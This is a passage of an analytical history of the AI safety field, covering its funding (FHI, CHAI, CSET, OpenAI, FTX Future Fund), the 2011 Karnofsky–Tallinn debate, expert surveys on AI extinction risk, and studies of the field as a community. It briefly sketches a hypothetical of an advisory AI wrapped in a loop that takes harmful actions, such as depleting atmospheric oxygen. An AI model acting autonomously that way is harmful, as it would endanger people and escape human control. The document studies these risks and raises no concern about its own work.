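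The headline figure was a maximum. The donors promised £6 million of it at the start and set the rest aside for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, last revised in January 2021, lists $12.25 million as the amount committed, which was probably between £9 million and £10 million. Sandberg adds that FHI never spent a large part of the grant, because the faculty limited and then froze its hiring.

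FHI turned to AI between 2009 and 2011, well before the large grants. The Future of Life Institute made its awards in 2015, and Open Philanthropy made its first grant to FHI in 2016, for research on biological risks.

Earlier funding had often drawn FHI into other subjects. The European Union paid for work on human enhancement, and Amlin paid for work on insurance, which Sandberg considers useful but "not a natural fit". If these funders had determined FHI's interests, it would probably have become a centre for the ethics of enhancement with a sideline in insurance, but it dropped both subjects.

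The Martin School gave FHI much more freedom. Its second round of funding, agreed in 2011, was for studying "future transformative technologies", which allowed work on AI without requiring it. The funding covered the years in which Bostrom finished *Superintelligence*. One private donor may have funded AI work specifically. Sandberg mentions an Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Safety that began before 2016, but he gives no exact date or amount.

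The later money is easy to misclassify. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, worth $20.4 million, and files only one, the 2017 grant for general support, under risks from advanced AI. Counting only that grant as AI funding would leave out nine-tenths of the total, but some of the rest paid for research on pandemics.

Open Philanthropy's 2018 award had named purposes, although Sandberg calls the funding "unrestricted". The largest parts were for a training programme for young researchers, for biosecurity and for the group working on AI governance, which the 2017 grant had already helped to fund. FHI's researchers had modelled how races between AI developers could cause a disaster before either grant, so the idea didn't come from Open Philanthropy, but its money helped them build the institute's largest team around it.

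### The sceptic who became the main funder

The Singularity Institute had no university backing and depended on private donors, including Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn encountered the institute's ideas before he gave it money. In a phone call in May 2011, he said the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention.

He was talking to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and later ran Open Philanthropy. The previous June, GiveWell (2010) had published Karnofsky's view that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But Karnofsky didn't think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

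Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited transcript of the call, together with six weeks of emails. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also took part. Karnofsky began by asking whether the institute had produced any papers or tools that would help make AI safe. Tallinn admitted that he knew little about its research, and said its most important contribution was pointing out the problem.

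Karnofsky also saw few of the technical achievements he would expect from people who hoped to contribute to AI. He suggested that the institute test itself by making a product it could sell, such as translation software. Tallinn, a programmer, vouched for the staff's intelligence and compared Karnofsky's suggestion to demanding that the cure for a terminal disease also have some other use. But he thought the institute already had enough money for what it was doing.

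Karnofsky's deeper worry was that the research might be useless even if the danger was real. He compared it to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He argued that by the time anyone could build a machine with general intelligence, people would have much better tools for thinking about how to make it safe. Amodei doubted that ideas like "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to what people eventually built. Tallinn replied that he put the probability of an AI disaster killing everyone in double digits, so starting too early was better than doing nothing.

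In the emails, they argued about what kind of machine people would build. Karnofsky imagined something like Google Maps, which plans a route but doesn't drive the car. The user would give it a goal, it would predict the results of different actions and suggest a plan, and the user would decide what to do. Karnofsky thought almost all software worked this way, and saw no reason a much more intelligent program should be different.

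Tallinn accepted that such a machine was possible but thought the arrangement was unstable, because somebody could connect it to a simple program that repeatedly queried it for the best next step towards a goal and then took that step. His example was a program that queried the machine about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that people wouldn't make such a connection until they were very confident it was safe.

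On 24 June Tallinn tried to state Karnofsky's position precisely. To him, Karnofsky seemed at least 99% confident that the first general AI would be an adviser of this kind, that it would have no dangerous side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a different kind of AI. Tallinn put the probability of all three being true at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky said the summary wasn't exactly his view, but might be close enough.

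In 2011, Karnofsky, who would later direct much of the field's money, was closer to Hibbard than to Yudkowsky in their old dispute over the cause of the danger from AI. He agreed that a powerful advisory machine would be dangerous, but said he would worry more about "a human using it to gain control of the world" than about it serving a paperclip maximiser.

In 2012 Karnofsky wrote on LessWrong that GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute, and set out his objections. The institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and commented that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute hadn't answered in clear writing. Karnofsky printed that comment at the top of the post.

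### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky explained his change of mind in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He had once treated the lack of expert support as the most important evidence against the Singularity Institute. He reasoned that if its argument were good, some computer scientists would have accepted it, so they presumably knew of a flaw. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the problem or afraid of looking unserious, but didn't seem to have definite reasons to dismiss it.

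Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out and thought its message was very similar to the one the Singularity Institute had been promoting without much success, but clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book, but it got a great deal of favourable attention. Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and Karnofsky found none of the criticisms convincing. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 persuaded him that the experts had no strong unstated counterargument. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

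This is good evidence that academic standing brought in money. Karnofsky had known the argument since 2007, but it persuaded him only after an Oxford professor had published it and a Berkeley professor had endorsed part of it. Martin's school had supported Bostrom while he wrote, so an early donor with broad interests helped produce the book that persuaded a much richer donor.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) called his shift from sceptic to advocate "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI. His opinion had a large effect because Open Philanthropy deliberately gave individual leaders a lot of influence over what it funded. By his own account, written afterwards, he changed his mind partly because progress in deep learning made him think that machines which act for themselves might be easier to build than tools that only give advice,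 as Google Maps does. He had also come to think better of effective altruists and of the institute's management.

Elon Musk's gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 made Karnofsky wonder whether the subject still needed more donors. Open Philanthropy looked closely at the institute's grant competition, which awarded $1.8 million to FHI's researchers, and decided to add its own money. Open Philanthropy then contracted with Daniel Dewey, whom FHI had hired in 2012, to survey the field, and in 2016 it made AI a priority.

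### Where Open Philanthropy's money went

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The funder's own pages give these totals for five recipients:

| Recipient | First grant | Total | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | 2019 | $101.9m | Advising policymakers |
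| OpenAI | 2017 | $30.0m | A role in the company's approach to safety |
| FHI, Oxford | 2016 | $20.4m | AI, biosecurity and training |
| CHAI, Berkeley | 2016 | $17.7m | Building an academic field |
| GPI, Oxford | 2018 | $17.6m | Research on how to do the most good |

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $5.6 million over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by Stuart Russell. It chose Russell because he seemed more focused on the risks it was concerned about than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority. He already had about $2.1 million from other sources, including a US defence research agency, but most of that was already committed, and he didn't plan to announce a centre without more funding. Open Philanthropy knew of no other likely donor.

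The grant probably created the centre, or at least allowed it to open in 2016, but it can't have created Russell's views, which he had been publishing since 2014. Open Philanthropy chose to fund him because he already held those views, and was open about doing so. It also wanted a well-funded centre at a major university to secure the subject's place within computer science. It later added $200,000 for students and postdoctoral researchers and renewed the main grant with $12 million over five more years. It also paid a publicity firm $17,000 to promote Russell's book *Human Compatible*.

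Open Philanthropy had more say over the terms of its grant to OpenAI. OpenAI, then a non-profit, had asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) proposed something much larger, a three-year, $30 million partnership in which Karnofsky would join the board and help oversee safety and governance. It argued that if powerful AI came within about 20 years, a leading developer would have far more influence over events than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk.

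Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly in 2001, when he wanted the most advanced projects to solve the safety problem. When OpenAI launched, it stressed the importance of distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might be dangerous, but noted before making the grant that OpenAI had moved closer to Open Philanthropy's position.

CSET, a think tank in Washington, received the most by a wide margin. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to launch it under Jason Matheny, a former director of the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy added grants of $8 million and $38.9 million in 2021. CSET confirms that Open Philanthropy was its main funder and puts its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million.

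The reasons for this grant differed from the arguments on the mailing lists. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* warns that national security officials too often equate safety with technological superiority, and names both arms races and accidents as dangers. Rivalry, which Yudkowsky had treated as secondary in 2003, was now one of the main reasons for the largest grant in the table. Open Philanthropy also worried that the think tank might prompt regulation too early. It wanted to give officials better advice, whereas Hibbard had wanted a public movement to make them act.

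GPI's grants are harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* lists the first, from 2018, under support for effective altruism. By August 2022, Open Philanthropy was classifying its support for GPI as work on global catastrophic risks, and it did the same for the next grant, though its description of the institute had hardly changed. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (October 2023)* adds another $3.1 million in the same category. A historian tracing funding by category would see a new donor interest, but only the label may have changed. GPI also published Thorstad's criticism of the arithmetic behind existential risk, so at least this funding wasn't conditional on agreement.

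Not every donor interested in AI pulled centres away from other subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) describes a $1 million grant to CSER. The institute had earlier funded a new director's post for five years. The achievements it lists include papers on catastrophic climate change and volcanic eruptions.

Several people from the field's earlier history reappear in these records on the funder's side. Muehlhauser, who had conceded many of Karnofsky's complaints in 2012, investigated the CSET grant. Dewey investigated the $200,000 grant to Berkeley. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the large award to FHI, had co-written a report for FHI in 2014. So some of the people who judged the field's proposals came from the field itself. This is some evidence that the grants strengthened a view the two sides already shared, rather than imposing an outsider's view of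 the problem.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its older articles, such as *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser, 2019), now carry a note with the former name and a warning that some content may be outdated.

### A dataset of 323 events

In July 2026 a LessWrong user posted a dataset that covers far more of the field. It contains 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, involving 129 people and organisations and 18 areas of work. Each event has a source and a rating of the compiler's confidence in it. The compiler also searched for preprints on 23 topics, as a rough measure of researchers' attention, and made an overall count that includes each safety paper only once. The dataset itemises only 79 grants, each with a recipient, year and amount, which total about $764 million.

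In the dataset, a topic's funding rarely matches the amount of research on it. Interpretability, which studies what happens inside a trained AI model, got about $1 million in itemised grants, but preprints on the topic rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. That is about 37 times as much research as would be expected from those grants at the field's average number of papers per dollar. AI governance got more money than would be expected from its number of papers.

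Researchers evidently weren't just following grants into interpretability. But AI companies do a lot of this research with their own staff, whose salaries don't appear in any list of grants, and the compiler counts venture capital separately. One interpretability start-up raised $50 million in venture capital. Preprint counts miss much of the policy research because it comes out as reports. CSET alone had produced more than 120 reports by the time it announced its increased funding.

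The compiler also finds that work on foundations and strategy, which includes most of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky did, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The first figure represents six of only nine events. The dataset has 82 events for the later period, excluding grants and investments, and 6% of those is about five. The number of events about foundations and strategy may therefore have barely changed, while the number of other events rose sharply.

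The early events are also an odd sample, because the dataset leaves out publications from before 2013, such as Bostrom's papers and *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Adding them would probably make the early share of theory even larger. The shift towards experiments and technical work is real, and Burden and colleagues describe it too, but the percentages are less precise than they look.

The dataset also records almost no funding from before 2014, although FHI received £1.3 million from Martin's school between 2006 and 2012, and some of the second round soon afterwards. It starts five years after the Singularity Institute began looking for donors. These gaps make the field appear to have developed its ideas without money and attracted donors later. That would fit the theory that money followed ideas, but the pattern is partly an effect of what the compiler collected.

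The records are incomplete even for later grants. The dataset lists $177 million in itemised grants from Open Philanthropy to all recipients, but the five recipients in the table above alone received $188 million, although some of that paid for work on subjects other than AI. The compiler also gives a figure of $304.5 million, based on the funder's annual totals, and warns against adding it to the itemised total.

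The rise in governance funding, one of the dataset's most striking trends, looks wrong for this reason. The dataset shows funding growing about 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Its figure for 2021 is $3.6 million, but Open Philanthropy gave CSET $46.9 million that year. The dataset also makes a smaller error by spreading the first grant to CHAI over two years instead of five.

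Governments clearly became major funders after Britain and then other countries began to fund safety institutes around 2023. The compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy at that time. Over the whole period, however, the dataset still has more money from philanthropists than from governments, about $415 million compared with $339 million, and several of the government figures are budgets for future years.

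Even the recent lead of government funding over philanthropy is doubtful. For 2024 to mid-2026, the dataset lists $335 million from all sources. At least $59 million of that came from a philanthropic donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so governments gave at most $276 million. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, had given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Together, these two donors gave at least $264 million, so government and philanthropic funding look roughly level.

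### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund got its money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to the dataset, it gave $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients between February and August 2022, including $6.6 million to Redwood Research, a technical non-profit. The compiler estimates the full amount at about $32 million. The grants stopped when FTX collapsed in November 2022, and some recipients had to give money back.

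The dataset compares the $18.7 million with a pledge of about $160 million. The pledge also covered causes other than AI, so the difference doesn't measure what AI researchers lost.

FTX's collapse is the closest thing in this history to an experiment on the effect of money. If FTX's grants had been sustaining support for a particular view of AI risk, that view should have lost support in 2023. Instead, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving more than doubled, from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023, and governments started to provide funding. The comparison is confounded, though, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the month FTX failed, and public interest in AI surged just as the money disappeared. FTX had also made grants for only half a year, which was probably too short a time to change what many researchers believed.

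### What never reaches a grant database

A public grant database lists only successful proposals. To show that donors selected one view over another, a historian would also need the proposals they rejected. The database would look the same if someone with a plan like Hibbard's for public control of AI had applied and been rejected, if that person had expected rejection and not applied, or if nobody had such a plan.

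Funders' published explanations have also become less detailed. *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* explains that Open Philanthropy stopped writing about its grants in depth by default in September 2016. Its page on Berkeley's centre, from the month before, gives Russell's other sources of income and forecasts a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. For a later grant of $1.6 million to FHI's training programme, Open Philanthropy refers readers to earlier write-ups for the pros and cons, and attributes the exact amount to a committee's "aggregated judgments".

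Recipients also reviewed many of these pages before publication, which gave both sides a chance to remove anything awkward. The OpenAI page discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Few grant pages would include that much detail about personal connections, so a lack of disclosed connections is poor evidence that none existed.

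Some critics think funders have influenced which topics are fashionable. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called interest in one branch of interpretability misguided and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". The dataset shows about $1 million in interpretability grants, which is some evidence against his claim about grantmakers but not against his claim about Anthropic.

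Self-censorship is even harder to trace, because the only way to find out about it is to ask researchers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process affected which projects people were willing to start, because nobody wanted to work for months on a paper the company might not let them publish. A researcher who depends on one large donor could make a similar calculation.

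## What surveys, fieldwork and citation studies show

In 1973, long before the mailing lists, the AI researcher Donald Michie described a poll of 67 computer scientists in Britain and America. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half thought it negligible, most of the others thought it substantial, and a few thought it overwhelming. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes the result in a review of earlier polls.

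Surveys since 2012 suggest that mild concern about existential risk from AI is common among AI researchers in general. But the people who work on it full time still do much of their training and publishing through their own programs and outlets.

### The Müller and Bostrom survey

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), invited about 550 people to take part in a survey. They asked when there would be a "high-level machine intelligence", able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity would be. They coined the term because people already associated phrases like "singularity" with particular groups. Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg helped to word the questions.

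| Group | Responses | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome | Existential catastrophe only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| Artificial General Intelligence conferences, 2012 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
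| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

The choice of groups affected the risk figures much more than it affected the dates. Of the 170 responses, 115 came from a 2011 conference that Müller had organised and 2012 conferences that he and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The two technical groups put the chance of a bad outcome at about 20%, compared with 31% for the whole sample. But even the most-cited authors gave existential catastrophe an 8% chance, much more than people would if they considered the subject science fiction.

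The invitation probably put some sceptics off. The letter to the most-cited authors said that the results would go into Bostrom's next book and gave its title, which includes the word "Dangers". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three answers. The two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group had. The third, from the 2011 conference, expected it earlier than that group's mean date but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom saw no support for the worry that the missing experts expected slower progress, but three answers are too few to settle the question.

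Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception", not to make well-founded predictions. They still concluded that the experts' answers were enough reason to study superintelligence "before it is too late". Bostrom cited the survey in *Superintelligence*, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes. Holden Karnofsky had treated the lack of expert support as the best evidence against the Singularity Institute, and many other people must have reasoned the same way. A survey is useful to a young field mainly because researchers can cite it to answer that objection without having to show that the experts are right.

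### The larger surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led four much bigger surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, 16 times as many as responded to Müller and Bostrom.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six such venues, about 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment. About 15% took part. If everyone else would have put the risk of extinction at zero, the true median would be zero, so how well the survey's median represents the whole group depends heavily on why people didn't reply.

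Some of the likely reasons for answering or not answering the survey don't appear to have skewed the results much. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left when they saw the word "extinction". Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have come from the AI safety community. The median probability given for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%, both overall and among people who had thought about the subject only a little or very little.

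That last result is good evidence that the 5% figure didn't come from worried people being more likely to respond. But it also makes the figure weaker evidence about AI, because people who say they have hardly thought about the question gave the same answer as everyone else.

The average was much higher than the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who got the most general version of the question. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. People who seldom use probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller, but this is unlikely to explain so many answers of 10% or more.

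The surveys also offer evidence on whether progress in AI created the concern. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2023 as in 2016, before ChatGPT. But from the 2022 survey to the 2023 one, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. So researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner without, on the whole, thinking it more likely to end in disaster. A median can hide changes at the extremes, though, and the team had widened the pool of respondents from two venues to six.

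### What the answers are worth

The dates depend heavily on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the 2023 median was about 69 years later when the question asked about "full automation of labor" instead of high-level machine intelligence. The review uses Müller and Bostrom's old definition of high-level machine intelligence, which makes the gap look more reasonable than it is. AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Since an occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, the two dates should be close.

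Turning the survey answers into a single date takes further judgement, because an analyst must fit a curve to each person's few numbers and then choose how to combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

The risk figures depend on who is answering. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave an average answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. These people had chosen to come, so their answers are weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The models learned from human writing, presumably including a good deal about AI risk, so their answers aren't independent evidence.

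Forecasters can check their short-range predictions about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Many of the forecasters were junior AI professionals who also thought advanced AI might have horrible consequences. Their record is some reason to take them seriously about the next year or two, but they can't build a similar record for predictions of human extinction.

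AI Impacts says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. It says it publishes them because people had often assumed that nobody who works in AI was worried, and the surveys show that this is false.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, refers to a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Its evidence includes the 38% of respondents in 2023 who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The other 62% gave it less than 10%. The survey supports a consensus that the risk isn't negligible, but not one about how large it is or whether a treaty should stop development.

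Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers might want this because they worry about extinction, unemployment or the power of AI companies, so the result doesn't measure belief in existential risk.

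Interviews are better at finding out reasons. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. This is close to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. But the researchers most often brought up the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. Their view of what would cause the harm is closer to Bill Hibbard's in 2003 than to Yudkowsky's.

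### AI safety as an epistemic community

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published a study of the AI safety field in the journal *First Monday*. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", by which they mean a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They examined four places where this happens:

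- **Online community-building.** Web forums and career advice bring people in and suggest what they should work on.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.
- **Research papers.** Members write about how to make AI safer, and often circulate the results on the same forums.
- **Prize competitions.** These offer money for work on problems the community considers important.

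Ahmed and colleagues describe these activities as reinforcing one another. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI and humanity's future, and decides to pursue a career reducing the danger. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. Müller and Bostrom's survey fits the pattern well. They polled people at conferences they had helped to run, and Bostrom included the results in *Superintelligence*, which later recruits read.

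A study like this can establish that the channels exist and that the same people and ideas pass through them, but it can't easily show how much difference they make. An official who worries about extinction may have got the idea from someone who came through the forums, from using ChatGPT, or from a newspaper. To tell these sources apart, a researcher would have to follow particular ideas into particular decisions, or compare similar officials who did and didn't have contact with the community.

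Political scientists generally use "epistemic community" for a network of experts whose knowledge gives them authority on a policy question. Under Ahmed and colleagues' definition, a group could qualify even if no government had ever listened to it, so their claim that members' jobs in industry, universities and policy organisations ensure continued input into the global debate needs separate evidence. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes further, citing the study as evidence of a culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking.

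Ahmed is open about being a critic. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says she wanted to understand why work on artificial general intelligence gets far more funding than work on the everyday harms of AI. She worries that journalists on philanthropically funded newsroom fellowships may be "laundering that ideology through major media". She estimates that about a fifth of the people on *Time*'s recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety, which may lead readers to mistake their views for a consensus.

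The study appeared in a special issue on AI and power. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. This doesn't make the study's description of the four channels wrong, but the researchers weren't looking for reasons the community's beliefs might be correct.

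The community hardly responded. When someone shared the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the post got three comments, and nobody said whether the description was accurate. One reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't find the main point, the poster explained that it wasn't their paper, and the third comment was about formatting.

Insiders have also done fieldwork. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked safety researchers what mistakes their community had made. The interviewer asked participants to give their own views and avoid deferring to other people's, which suggests that the interviewer thought deference might be a problem.

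### Who works with whom, and on what

Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies harms such as biased or unaccountable decisions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics. They counted co-authorships, not citations, so researchers who cite each other but never write together would appear unconnected.

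The researchers started with 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues, published between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both. They then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

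Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Both results point to a real separation between the two groups.

The division is probably less sharp than the overall same-group figure of 83.1% suggests. Just over half the authors in the network (2,328 of 4,564) had used both vocabularies. The same-group figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) are also both below the overall figure, presumably because of how the calculation treats authors who used both.

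The evidence that only a few people connect safety and ethics is weaker still. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the two fields, and removing 100 leading authors reduces that share to zero. But when the field labels are randomly shuffled, the figures are 52.9% and zero. Most of this reliance on a few authors comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone, and has little to do with safety and ethics.

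Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, looked at what safety researchers study. In November 2023 they searched two large academic databases for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added others by following references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 after reading the results.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, for example a classifier that fails when some of its training labels are wrong. Other groups covered deliberate attacks, poor monitoring, and machines that do dangerous things while learning by trial and error. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, and only some of its papers discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, as in aviation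 or medicine, and that treating it as a project about extinction puts off people who could contribute.

The search method partly explains this result. Statisticians and engineers use the word "robust" for many problems that have nothing to do with superintelligence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out forums and most preprints (papers posted online before peer review), though they acknowledge that both are important for safety research. The review shows that a large body of peer-reviewed safety work can be done without reference to existential risk, but not that the two histories are separate, because it classifies papers by topic and not by what motivated or paid for them. One of the 11 starting papers was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Roytburg and Miller regard as the paper that turned Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns into a technical agenda.

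In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) made a larger version of their earlier map that included more of the missing work. They found 1,770 ethics papers easily because two established conferences publish them. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety, so they added to their original 383 safety papers by collecting 1,397 more from a list of research organisations and individuals. The list included FHI, the Global Priorities Institute, MIRI and the centres at Cambridge and Berkeley. This means 78% of the safety papers came from a search based on that list instead of an academic database.

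On this map, ethics researchers concentrate on injustice and harms that have already happened, while safety researchers try to prevent harms from future capabilities. Both groups worry about a lack of transparency, results that others can't reproduce, and weak governance.

All these counts depend on where researchers draw the field's boundary. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the best definition would include any research aimed at reducing harm from AI. They think many safety researchers would agree if asked, but that in practice these researchers treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. The choice of definition also affects whom governments invite as experts on AI safety.

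### Publishing outside academia

Safety researchers had reasons to build their own channels. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that most academics considered the subject "very fringe" until quite recently. Safety is now a popular topic in computer science departments, but the separate channels have grown too. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

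The main argument for these channels is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. The delay matters most to people who expect machines to match human abilities within a couple of years. Peer review in computer science is also in poor condition, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews. Researchers throughout machine learning post preprints for similar reasons, so preprints alone don't set AI safety apart.

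Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, far more than a university could afford, and only the developers can fully examine the most advanced systems. The need for access is a good reason to work at an AI company, but not to publish on a forum. Even at the companies, some employees have little more access than academics.

The argument against the separate channels is that they make outside criticism easy to miss. According to Transformer, some researchers who study language processing are frustrated that newcomers to interpretability often reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with the mainstream venues. Researchers need the trust of existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities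 gave him for not publishing in the usual places, including that everybody they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for outside checks in ten alignment papers. None supported its main claim by citing an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break the system. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten seriously discussed their own limitations. The pilot can't show that leaving academia caused the lack of outside checks, because it had no comparison group of ordinary AI papers, where Navaie says independent verification is also limited.

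Forums can produce serious criticism. On mailing lists in 2006, Hibbard and Hanson found real weaknesses in Yudkowsky's draft chapters within days, though the published book left out much of that argument. But both men were already on the lists. A journal editor can send a paper to a specialist who has never heard of the author and has no interest in the community, whereas a forum depends on whoever chooses to take part. In *Disciplined iconoclasm*, a commenter makes a similar case for academic publishing and cites David Thorstad, whose own objections to the arithmetic of existential risk were published through an Oxford institute.

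## What government documents show

Ahmed and colleagues argued that members of the AI safety community have a continuing say in policy because some of them hold jobs in government and policy organisations. Official records allow a partial check on this claim. They contain three kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- **Contact.** An official meets a researcher, calls them as a witness or quotes them. Officials hear from many people and ignore most of them, so contact shows only that someone had a chance to learn about the idea.
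- **Personnel.** Someone from an institute, or from a programme that its funders pay for, takes a government job. They can now act on the idea, although the government may have hired them for other reasons, such as technical skill.
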